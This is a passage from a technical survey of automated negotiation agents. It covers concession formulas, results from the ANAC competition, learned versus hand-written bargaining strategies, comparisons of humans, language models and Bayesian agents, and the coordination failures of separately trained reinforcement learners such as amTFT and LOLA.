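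One number can drive both rules. At each moment the program has a target, the value it currently demands for itself. It proposes a deal worth that much and accepts any offer worth at least as much. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings described ways of setting the target in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (1998). In the time-based version, which researchers still use as a benchmark, the target depends only on the clock:

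target(t) = min + (max − min) · (1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k) · (t/T)^(1/e)

Here T is the deadline, max is the highest possible demand, and min is the lowest demand the program will make. The constant k is the fraction of this range that the program gives up at the start, usually zero. The concession factor, e, controls how quickly the program concedes. If e is 1, the target falls steadily. If e is below 1, the program concedes mostly near the deadline, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware strategy. If e is above 1, the program is a Conceder and gives up most of the range early.

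Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and the share each demands falls from 1 to 0.2 as t runs from 0 to 1. The formula for each agent's demand is then 1 − 0.8t^(1/e), and the agents settle once their demands add up to no more than the whole pie.

| First agent | Second agent | Time of the deal | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (e = 1) | Steady (e = 1) | 0.625 | 50% / 50% |
| Late (e = 0.2) | Late (e = 0.2) | 0.91 | 50% / 50% |
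| Late (e = 0.2) | Steady (e = 1) | 0.84 | 67% / 33% |
| Stops at 0.55 | Stops at 0.55 | never | 0% / 0% |

An agent that concedes late takes two thirds of the pie from one that concedes steadily, because the steady agent has given up most of its range before the late one starts conceding. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agent concede late. If both do, the agents still divide the pie equally, but they come close to missing the deadline. In talks of only ten rounds, their demands would still add up to about 1.06 times the pie in the ninth, so one lost message in the tenth could leave both with nothing. Rubinstein's bargainers avoid this delay by working out how much the other side loses by waiting, but a time-based agent bases its demands only on how much time has passed.

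If two agents each refuse to accept less than 55 percent of the pie, they never settle, because their demands always total at least 110 percent. Either would be better off with 45 percent, or even 30, than with nothing. Neither rule is unreasonable by itself, and each would produce a deal with a partner willing to take 45 percent.

Other programs respond to the opponent's behaviour. A relative tit-for-tat agent concedes in proportion to the other side's recent concessions. For a seller of rice, the rule is

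next ask = last ask × (buyer's earlier bid / buyer's later bid)

with the result kept inside the seller's limits. If the buyer goes up from $1.10 to $1.21, the ratio is about 0.91, and a seller that last asked for $1.90 comes down to $1.73. If the buyer repeats its bid, the seller repeats its ask. Such an agent doesn't reward a partner for waiting, but two of them will stay where they are unless something makes one of them move first.

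An opponent model is more useful when a deal has several terms, because it helps a program find packages that suit both sides. Many programs estimate the opponent's preferences by counting how often it has asked for each option. In the doctoral dissertation *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) notes that these simple counts have performed better than more elaborate Bayesian models.

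Even a time-based agent can waste value if it chooses badly among packages that it likes equally. In one of Chang's tests, an agent that conceded steadily picked at random among packages that met its target. When it instead conceded first on the issue it valued least, the deals reached the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither side can do better without the other doing worse, and its opponent's average reward rose from 1.84 to 2.61.

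### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The main public test of these programs is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began with seven participants in 2010 and has since attracted more than 850 (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*). In a typical edition, every agent negotiates with every other over a series of scenarios. The two agents take turns making offers before a deadline, and neither knows the other's preferences. The organisers rank agents by the average value each gets from its deals, and in some years also by social welfare, the sum of both sides' values.

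The toughest bargainer has not always won. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) recounts that Agent K won ANAC in 2010, although later experiments classified another entrant, IAMCrazyHaggler, as the most competitive. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports a tournament modelled on ANAC in which a hardliner that refused to concede reached a deal in 49.6 percent of its sessions. It got everything it wanted in those sessions and nothing in the rest, so it averaged 0.496 on a scale from 0 to 1. A conceding agent made deals in 96.4 percent of its sessions and averaged 0.577, though its opponents averaged 0.848. The winner was a hand-written program whose settings had been tuned by an algorithm, so its strategy was partly learned.

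The organisers have changed the challenge repeatedly. The 2014 edition used scenarios with around 10^30 possible deals, and the 2019 and 2020 editions gave agents only partial knowledge of their own side's preferences. The main league of 2022, which Renting analysed, had nineteen agents, which could save data about each opponent and use it the next time they met. In each run of the tournament, every pair met 50 times, with a new random scenario and a 60-second limit each time. If they reached no deal, neither side got anything for that session.

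DreamTeam109Agent came first in both individual value and social welfare. It began by holding out for high-value deals, but became more lenient towards opponents it had done badly against before. It also tried to predict the last round and accept whatever was then on offer. Its ranking depended heavily on this learning. When Renting reran the tournament with a corrected version of another entrant, DreamTeam109Agent came third by individual value, but it fell to 17th when the agents' records were erased after every session.

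In the rerun, 18.4 percent of sessions ended without a deal, though any deal would have been worth at least as much to each side as no deal. The top scorer, ChargingBoul, failed to agree in about 11 percent of its sessions. AgentFish failed in only 0.3 percent but came 16th, because its deals gave it an average of 0.590 and its opponents 0.911. The agreement rate fell from 93 percent in the scenarios where the two sides' preferences conflicted least to 68 percent in those where they conflicted most.

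These results come from cross-play between programs written by different teams. Renting also had each agent negotiate with a copy of itself, so cross-play and self-play can be compared directly. The table shows the average value to the agent named on the left, for four of the 19 entrants.

| | Against MiCROAgent | Against ChargingBoul | Against ProcrastinAgent | Against AgentFish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
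| MiCROAgent | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.104 | 0.875 |
| ChargingBoul | 0.764 | 0.809 | 0.490 | 0.943 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.085 | 0.683 | 0.377 | 1.000 |
| AgentFish | 0.715 | 0.540 | 0.389 | 0.772 |

MiCROAgent has one of the simplest rules in the competition. It ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and proposes the best one first. It moves to the next deal on its list only when the opponent makes a new proposal, and otherwise repeats an earlier one. It accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. Two copies playing each other always reach a Pareto-optimal deal. But when MiCROAgent played ProcrastinAgent, both scored so low that most of their sessions must have ended without a deal. An agent that concedes only in response to new proposals can still be near the top of its list when time runs out.

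MiCROAgent finished tenth in the rerun. Renting then asked which program a principal should choose if the other side could also choose freely. Both sides choosing MiCROAgent was an equilibrium. The only other pure equilibrium was both choosing SuperAgent, which gave each side 0.767. ChargingBoul had the highest average, but a principal facing it would do better with a different program.

The ranking also depended on who else entered. Renting recalculated it for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more entrants and found that every agent came first in some of them. ChargingBoul won about 179,000 of the roughly 262,000 groups that included it, while SmartAgent, last in the full tournament, won 583. A hard bargainer does well among agents that concede, but among hard bargainers a more flexible agent can win because it makes some deals. Renting concludes that average scores don't give a reliable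 ranking, and he found no clear replacement. A high place in a tournament is good evidence only of how an agent will do against a similar mix of opponents.

Learned strategies have had mixed results in recent editions. In the 2025 main league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals it made. A job hunter, for example, collected offers from several employers and kept the best. Two agents tied for first with a score of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals, while SAC Agent used a time-based concession strategy with a reinforcement learner controlling how fast it conceded.

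Hand-written rules won the supply-chain league, in which agents run factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. Aydoğan and colleagues report that, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules specific to the game instead of complex opponent models. AlmostEqualAgent, one of three joint winners in the simpler track, tried to reach agreement quickly by sharing the surplus proportionally. The previous year's winner in that track still had the highest score. The league had kept its 2024 rules and entrants could reuse earlier agents' published code, which favoured programs that people had already refined for the same task.

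### Learned strategies against hand-written ones

Chang trained his networks to negotiate over three issues within 20 rounds. Complete control of the issues was worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the network and 3, 2 and 1 points to its opponent. Each side could get at most 6 points, and the Nash solution gave each 4. The network lost a point if time ran out.

A time-based opponent is so predictable that one can calculate the best moment to accept its offer. If the opponent's lowest demand is zero and each round of delay leaves a fraction d of the value, accepting in round t is worth (t/T)^(1/e) · d^t to the other side. This is largest at

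t = −1 / (e · ln d)

or at the deadline, if that comes first. With 20 rounds and a 10 percent loss per round, the best time to accept a steady conceder's offer is around round 9 or 10, when it is giving away a little under half. When waiting costs nothing, it is best to hold out until the last possible moment.

In the tests where delay lowered the payoff, one network learned to stop, on average, within 8 percent of the ideal time. Where delay did not lower the payoff, the networks learned to make offers that the opponent would refuse, so that it would keep conceding. They usually settled a little early, since missing the deadline would have left them with nothing. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, two of the three versions that Chang tested averaged about 5 points out of 6, close to what the network gets from a Pareto-optimal deal that leaves the opponent with 3.

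Chang also trained networks against two kinds of tit-for-tat agent. The relative version measured concessions only by its own preferences and ended up giving way on the issues it cared about most. The network learned to steer it towards the deal worth 5 to the network and 3 to the opponent. A Bayesian version estimated the network's preferences from its past offers, matched the size of its concessions and then chose the package the network would probably like best. Against this version, the network learned to accept a deal near the Nash solution within four moves. The networks had the same design and reward in both tests, so the fairer result came from the opponent's rule, not from a built-in preference for fairness.

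Two networks were trained together. After about 1,600 training steps, the one that decided whether to accept offers began letting some talks fail. Both lost by this, but the network making the offers then became more generous. Chang describes this as a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational player wouldn't carry out. It worked between networks that had learned to respond to each other, but a fixed hand-written opponent might have kept making the same offers until the deadline.

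Chang used only one pair of preferences and suggested testing such networks against ANAC programs. Renting later ran such a test. He represented each negotiation as a graph, with a point for every issue connected to points for its possible values. His network applied the same calculations to every point of a given kind, so it could handle scenarios of different sizes, such as four issues or ten, without a redesign. He trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

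Renting trained his network for two million steps on random scenarios with between 200 and 1,000 possible deals. He then tested it in 1,000 negotiations against each opponent, using scenarios that were not in the training set. It did well against three time-based agents and one that made random offers. When he added agents from the 2022 competition and trained it again, its results became much worse against every opponent, including the four simple ones. Unfamiliar opponents can't explain the drop, because the network had trained against all of them.

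Renting's explanation is that the network couldn't tell opponents apart well enough to adapt to them. Its input contained each side's last offer and how often each side had proposed each value, but not the order of the proposals. An opponent that was slowly conceding could therefore look the same as one that was moving back and forth. The competition agents also tended to hold out until just before the deadline. To learn how to respond, the network would have had to keep refusing for many rounds, with no apparent benefit, before it had any chance of a reward. Including the full history of proposals in the input might help the network tell opponents apart, but Renting left this to future work.

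### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a hand-written Bayesian agent in the same trading game. Tournaments don't show how automated bargainers compare with people.

Groups of three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90, both can gain by trading blue chips for green. In each of nine turns, one player in rotation proposed exchanging one colour for another, and the other two decided at the same time whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game was played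 in versions with two, three and four colours.

The human groups played 144 games and made 1,296 proposals. Each participant received $4 plus the gain from one randomly selected game. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The language models got simple instructions based on those for the human players. In a second version, they generated several proposals and chose the best, but this made little difference.

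The Bayesian agent kept a list of the values that the other players might have. It chose the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone would accept. It assumed that the others would take any trade that made them better off, and followed the same rule itself. After each response, it removed the values that didn't fit. For instance, if another player refused three blue chips for two green ones, the agent ruled out any values that would have made this trade profitable for that player.

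The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without making any player worse off. They point out that bargainers with private information can't be expected to reach this limit, because of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

| Group | Share of the largest possible gain with 2 / 3 / 4 colours | Proposer's average gain in accepted trades, 3 colours | Chips offered per chip requested in accepted trades, 3 colours |
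|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% / 59% / 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 62% / 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% / 42% / 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% / 80% / 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o agents achieved similar totals in different ways. People usually proposed trading about equal numbers of chips, although the chips were worth different amounts. GPT-4o agents often offered more chips than they asked for, and the other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. Both groups missed better trades. GPT-4o agents in particular gave away chips early that they could have traded more profitably later. The Bayesian agents made more demanding proposals and had many refused, but made larger gains. Their lead over people was statistically clear with three or four colours, but not with two.

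People played only with people, GPT-4o only with GPT-4o, and Bayesian agents only with other Bayesian agents. The study therefore shows how much value each type created with its own kind and how it did so. We can't conclude that a Bayesian agent would beat a person, or that GPT-4o would reach a deal with a Bayesian agent more easily than a person would.

The Bayesian agent's result depends especially on its partners. It assumed that others would accept any profitable trade, and in these groups they did. A person might refuse a trade worth ten cents because the proposer stood to gain $3. The agent would then wrongly conclude that the trade was worth nothing to that person and base its next proposals on that mistake. GPT-4o's generosity might make deals with people easier, but it could also let a more demanding partner take most of the gain. Qian and colleagues raise this risk of exploitation,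 but measuring it would require a mixed group. Both language models date from May 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

### Predictable rules and new settings

Readable rules let developers find some failures before releasing their agents. Developers can see from the formulas that two agents with floors of 0.55 will never agree, and lower one of the floors. They can also guarantee that an agent will never accept less than a set amount. The same applies when a developer writes a full concession schedule into a language model's prompt, as long as the model follows it.

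Hand-written programs aren't always readable, however. Renting had to treat most of the 2022 entrants as black boxes because their designers had combined many rules and tuned many settings. MiCROAgent is easy to follow, but a program with dozens of adjusted thresholds may be little easier to predict than a network. Opponents can also exploit a rule that is readable to partners. Chang's networks learned to wait for time-based agents to concede, even though they never saw the agents' formulas.

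Rules that work well in one setting may also depend on features of that setting that nobody noticed. MiCROAgent's strategy beat some of the best earlier agents on the scenarios from 2012 and 2013. In many of those scenarios, the two sides happened to arrive close to the Nash solution if they moved down their lists of offers in equal steps. All the agents did worse in the less balanced scenarios of 2022 than in the balanced ones. Renting argues that manual design limits researchers to strategies that people can think of, and that they may have to accept learned strategies that are hard to explain.

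His own experiments don't yet make a strong case for this exchange. His network coped with new scenarios but not with a wide range of opponents, and agents from separate developers need to cope with both. In a market whose terms rarely change, a simple published rule is probably the better choice, provided it doesn't concede too much to a patient opponent. SAC Agent's method, in which training sets only the pace of a hand-written formula, may suit markets that change more often. A developer could still give such an agent a fixed floor that others can read, but they couldn't calculate in advance when it would reach a deal.

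## Experiments with reinforcement learners trained apart

The learned bargainers in Chang's and Renting's experiments played against hand-written programs or partners they had trained with. Agents trained by two different companies, however, first meet after release. Stastny and colleagues tested this case in 2021 by pairing agents from separate training runs, using two training methods known to produce cooperation. Some of their games had one obvious way to cooperate and others had several. Their paper appeared in November. A working draft from March reports a smaller set of experiments, with figures that appear only in that draft.

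### Choosing a rule, detecting deviations and punishing them

Many methods for training agents to cooperate without being exploited fit a scheme that Clifton sketched in his 2020 research agenda. The two sides choose a welfare function and work out the pair of strategies that maximises it. Each agent then plays its strategy from the pair and watches for signs that the other has deviated. If it finds any, it switches to a punishment strategy, which leaves the other side worse off than if it had not deviated.

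Suppose two agents trade a kilogram of rice every week at $1.50. If the buyer's agent pays only $1.40 one week, the seller's agent can refuse to sell the next week. The buyer has then saved 10 cents but lost a deal worth 50 cents, so underpaying left it worse off. But the refusal only deters underpayment if both agents regard $1.50 as the right price. If the buyer's agent had learned that $1.40 was fair, it would see the refusal as unprovoked and might punish the seller in return.

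An agent can detect deviations by comparing its partner's actions with the cooperative ones, by checking whether its own rewards are lower than expected, or by using a trained classifier. It can then punish the partner briefly or permanently. Permanent punishment is the strongest deterrent in theory, but a single false alarm ends cooperation for good.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Most games have no single move called "cooperate", so an agent first has to learn what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this with a method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017).

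The developer trains two pairs of policies in self-play. In one pair, both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs as their reward, so they learn to cooperate. In the other pair, each agent receives only its own payoff, and these agents learned to defect in the games that Lerer and Peysakhovich studied.

After release, the amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner does something that this policy wouldn't have done, the agent estimates how much the partner gained from it:

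debit = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)

Here s is the current state of the game, a is the partner's action and c is the cooperative action. Q is the partner's expected total payoff after a given action if both sides cooperate from then on. The agent can estimate Q by simulating the game many times, starting half the simulations with a and half with c.

The agent keeps a running total of these debits. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for just long enough to make the partner lose more than α times what it gained, where α is a safety factor. If α is 1.5 and the partner has gained 3 points, the partner has to lose more than 4.5 points. If it loses 2 points in each round of punishment, the punishment lasts three rounds. The agent then clears the total and returns to cooperation.

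Because the debit measures payoffs, the agent doesn't punish a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the Coin Game, where two players, red and blue, collect coins on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two agents that always cooperated and 2 for two defectors. Agents that responded to any unexpected action by defecting for the rest of the game also averaged 2.

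The method relies on Lerer and Peysakhovich's stated assumption that all cooperative policies work together and divide the total in the same way. Otherwise, they write, the agents must also settle how to split the gains, a problem the paper leaves aside. They suggest that a developer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective. Stastny and colleagues did this and called the result amTFT(w), where w is any welfare function. A person specifies the welfare function and the rule for switching to punishment, and training produces the policies.

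### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The other method, known as LOLA, trains each agent to maximise only its own payoff, with no welfare function, while taking into account how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues described it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, as if the other agent would never change. A LOLA learner assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary learning step and tries to improve its own payoff after that step. The first agent's update is

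change in θ₁ = δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the size of the agent's own step, and η is the size it assumes for the other agent's step. The first term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies what the first agent would gain from a change in the other agent by its influence over that change.

For example, suppose θ₁ measures how reliably the first agent rewards cooperation and θ₂ measures how often the second agent cooperates. Each unit increase in θ₁ directly lowers the first agent's payoff by 1 point, so an ordinary learner rewards cooperation less. But it also raises the second agent's incentive to cooperate by 1, and each unit increase in θ₂ raises the first agent's payoff by 3. If η is 0.5, the two terms add up to δ × (−1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1) = 0.5δ. The LOLA learner therefore rewards cooperation more, because it expects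 this to raise its own payoff.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent scores −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of ordinary learners −1.98. The LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81 percent of cases. In the Coin Game, about 80 percent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This version of LOLA needs access to the other agent's parameters during training, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. When Foerster and colleagues had the agents estimate these parameters from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 percent.

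Two LOLA agents that train together also misjudge each other. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other's learning without adapting in return. In cross-play, both policies are already fixed, so neither agent can shape the other, and each can only apply what it learned with its training partner.

### Four games and one score

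Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two standard games and two new ones. The new games are bargaining problems in which the two sides have unequal positions.

| Game | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Do the agents disagree about the best deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

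In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), described in the theory section, both agents choose B or S each round and get nothing if they choose differently. In the bargaining Coin Game, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at once. Both players have to step onto the Cooperation coin at the same time to collect it, and one benefits more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin, but under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

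The researchers gave their amTFT agents either the utilitarian welfare function or an inequity-averse one, which takes the sum of the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two sides' recent rewards. To compare results across games, they used a normalised score:

score = the largest value, over the welfare functions w being tested, of [w(result) − w(breakdown)] / [w(best outcome) − w(breakdown)]

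A pair of agents scores 1 if its result is the best possible under any one of the welfare functions. Suppose the inequality penalty equals the difference in average payoffs. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), the best utilitarian value is 5 and the best inequity-averse value is 4, so either agreement scores 1 if the agents keep to it. If they match on B, which pays (4, 1), in only half the rounds and get nothing in the rest, they average (2, 0.5) and score 2.5/5, or 0.5.

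This avoids favouring one idea of fairness over the other, but it gives a lower score to any fair deal that neither function selects. Under the same assumptions, alternating between the two agreements gives (3, 1.5), which scores only 0.9 even though the Nash rule would select it. The score also doesn't show which side conceded.

### Results in cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, so the researchers classified them by the outcome they had reached with their training partners.

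The March draft gives average payoffs per round for the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), based on 40 training runs of each kind.

| Agents | Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian | Self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian | Cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
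| amTFT, both inequity-averse | Self-play and cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | Cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost about half their combined payoff when they met unfamiliar partners. Their policies could take only the previous round into account, and most training pairs had settled on one of three simple patterns: always B, always S, or alternating between them. All three are Pareto-optimal, but two agents that have learned different patterns repeatedly fail to coordinate. Some pairs also fell short of a Pareto-optimal result in training. The first agent averaged 2.69 and the second 1.34. If every pair had reached a Pareto-optimal result with the same average for the first agent, the second would have averaged about 1.65.

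The amTFT agents with different welfare functions failed to coordinate, as the theory predicts. One always played B and the other always played S. Neither punished the other, because a mismatch in this game benefits no one and so doesn't count as cheating. The agents had no way to respond to a partner with a different welfare function. The result was the same when the agents swapped welfare functions.

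In the bargaining Coin Game, the outcome did depend on which agent followed which rule. In the November paper, amTFT agents that shared a welfare function scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. When the first agent was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, they scored 0.12, but with the rules swapped they scored 0.92. The payoffs suggest an explanation. An inequity-averse agent that benefits less from the Cooperation coin sometimes takes a Disagreement coin to even things out, and its utilitarian partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. When the inequity-averse agent benefits more, it would accept its partner taking a Disagreement coin, but the utilitarian partner never does, so there is nothing to punish. The researchers confirm that amTFT agents in this game sometimes punished partners that were only following a different impartial rule.

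One arrangement of the mismatched agents worked nearly as well as a shared rule, scoring 0.92, while the other almost completely failed, scoring 0.12. A developer who looked only at the average, about half the available value, might miss this difference.

The researchers discarded some results, which affects how reliable these comparisons are. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), training with the utilitarian function sometimes produced agents that settled on (2, 2), and the researchers left these agents out. This makes the comparison between welfare functions cleaner, but two developers who agreed on the utilitarian rule and didn't check the result could see more failures than the table suggests. The researchers also discarded LOLA runs in the bargaining Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

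Nearly all the LOLA agents that remained in that game had learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian", and pairing them with the others caused little extra failure. The evidence that different welfare functions cause severe losses in this game therefore comes from the amTFT agents, whose welfare functions were assigned by a person.

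### Agents that accept more than one rule

Norm-adaptive agents can follow different rules in different circumstances. Stastny and colleagues built a simple version, amTFT(W), by replacing the single welfare function with a set of acceptable ones. The agent starts with one function drawn from the set. If its partner's behaviour doesn't fit that function, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another. If so, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes its partner only if the behaviour looks like cheating under every function in its set.

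Suppose both agents accept the utilitarian and the inequity-averse functions but start with different ones. After each mismatch, both draw again at random, with an even chance of drawing the same function. They need two draws on average, and the chance that they still disagree after five is 1 in 32. If one agent accepts only the inequity-averse function, the agent that accepts both will eventually draw it, and both will then keep it. If one accepts only the utilitarian function and the other only the inequity-averse one, they will never match, however many times they draw.

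The experiments matched this reasoning. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the worst pairing had scored 0.12. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69. Making the utilitarian agent flexible instead raised it to 0.91, as did making both flexible.

### Why flexible agents give way

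A flexible agent that meets a rigid one always ends up following the rigid agent's rule. The March draft shows what this costs with a slightly different procedure. Before the game, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the agents choose at random from the functions they share. Otherwise, each uses its own default. These are the payoffs in the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2), with the first agent's payoff first:

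| | Second accepts only utilitarian | Second accepts only inequity-averse | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts only utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts only inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. The first agent's developer could then raise that agent's payoff to 4 by making it accept only the utilitarian welfare function. The second agent's developer could likewise raise its payoff to 2 by making it accept only the inequity-averse one. If both developers do this, both agents get nothing, so the choice between flexibility and rigidity is a game of Chicken.

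Suppose each developer either accepts both functions or insists on the one that favours its own agent. In one equilibrium, as in the demand game with shares of 60 and 40 cents, each developer insists one time in three, so both insist and the agents fail to coordinate one time in nine.

Flexibility puts an agent at a disadvantage only because the two sides prefer different conventions. An agent that does equally well driving on the left or the right loses nothing by letting its partner choose.

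Stastny and colleagues argue that replacing a single welfare function with a set that contains it makes neither side worse off and may help both. This is true when the partner is rigid. If the first agent accepts only the utilitarian function and its partner accepts only the inequity-averse one, the first agent raises both payoffs from 0 to 2 by becoming flexible. But if the partner is already flexible, the same change lowers the first agent's payoff from 4 to 3. A developer who expects their agent to meet mostly flexible partners therefore has a reason to build a rigid one.

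The November paper also shows that better training can't remove this problem completely. Suppose the first agent holds out for (4, 1), the second holds out for (2, 2), and each arrangement is an equilibrium when both agents follow it. The first agent can't average more than 2 by holding out, because it would then gain by abandoning the (2, 2) arrangement, which wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second agent can't average more than 1. Together they can get at most 3, compared with 5 if they agreed on (4, 1) or 4 if they agreed on (2, 2). An agent can do better against partners with different rules only by adopting a strategy that some other partner could exploit.

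Even so, (2, 1) is much better than the (0, 0) that mismatched amTFT agents got. Two agents could reach it by matching on B in a third of the rounds, matching on S in another third, and failing to match in the rest. In principle, agents could get this much without becoming exploitable if they had a way to coordinate, but without one they may do much worse. The paper proves that some strategies that are optimal when both sides follow the same rule end in permanent mutual punishment when the rules differ.

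### Limits of the experiments

All the games had two players, and each agent knew the other's payoffs. LOLA needed this information during training, and amTFT also needed it during play. Real negotiators usually keep their limits private, so an agent would find it harder to tell whether its partner was following a different rule or cheating. A cheater could also pretend to follow whichever rule justified its behaviour.

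In the simplest games, a LOLA policy had only a handful of parameters, and the other agents were small neural networks. The agents couldn't talk to each other or propose a compromise that their designers hadn't included. The norm-adaptive agents chose from a short list of human-written welfare functions and switched between them using a hand-coded procedure. With a long list, two agents drawing at random could take a long time to find a match.

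The agents in each comparison also came from one research group and used the same code, algorithm and game. They had different random seeds and sometimes different welfare functions, but not different developers or base models. These differences are enough to cause a breakdown, but the results can't be used to estimate how often agents from real companies would fail.

### Later evidence from separately trained agents

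No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published by October 2026. Later studies test parts of the explanation, including whether separate training causes failures even when agents share a goal. Hu and colleagues' results in Hanabi show that it can, but more recent experiments show that it doesn't have to. Wolski and colleagues paired agents from different implementations that had trained with a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. These pairs averaged 4.85 points, compared with 4.89 for pairs from the same implementation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. Road users mostly share the goal of avoiding collisions, so these results don't conflict with the failures in bargaining games.

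Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on how both agents had trained. Stastny and colleagues paired agents that had each trained with a method designed to encourage cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), which paired language models in four simple games, found that some models always cooperated with copies of themselves but fell into mutual defection with a smaller model that tended to defect. Weis and colleagues found that their learners also fell into mutual defection if they had trained only against another learner instead of a varied group of partners. Having one obvious way to cooperate removes disagreement over which deal to choose, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar partner will cooperate.

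The study of language models also included a game like the one with B and S, where each player prefers a different way of coordinating. Which agreement the larger models reached depended on which player's position each model took, not on which models were playing. However, the option they tended to choose was also listed first in the instructions, which may explain the result.

Agents trained with different versions of opponent shaping, the approach that LOLA introduced, can also score poorly together. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma played on a grid, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that two methods each earned about 16 points when paired with themselves, but only about 7 and 5 when paired with each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) has since applied the approach to language models.

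*Fairness over Equality* (2026) questions the inequity-averse welfare function itself. It argues that rewards based on equality can penalise agents that cooperate fully but are in positions that naturally earn different amounts, and proposes measuring each agent's payoff against what that agent could have earned. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), one simple way to do this is to divide each agent's payoffs by the most it can get, which is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. The two agreements become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the equal outcome is now an even mixture of them, which is also the deal the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects. The adjustment may well be fairer, but if one developer adopts it while others keep the original function, their agents will have one more rule to disagree about.

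Researchers have also tried to train flexibility instead of coding it by hand. *ConventionPlay* (2026) starts with a group of trained agents and uses their cross-play scores to identify which ones share a convention. The method aims to produce agents that can follow several conventions, much like an amTFT(W) agent with several welfare functions. But its measure of success is the joint payoff, which doesn't show what an agent gives up by following its partner's convention.

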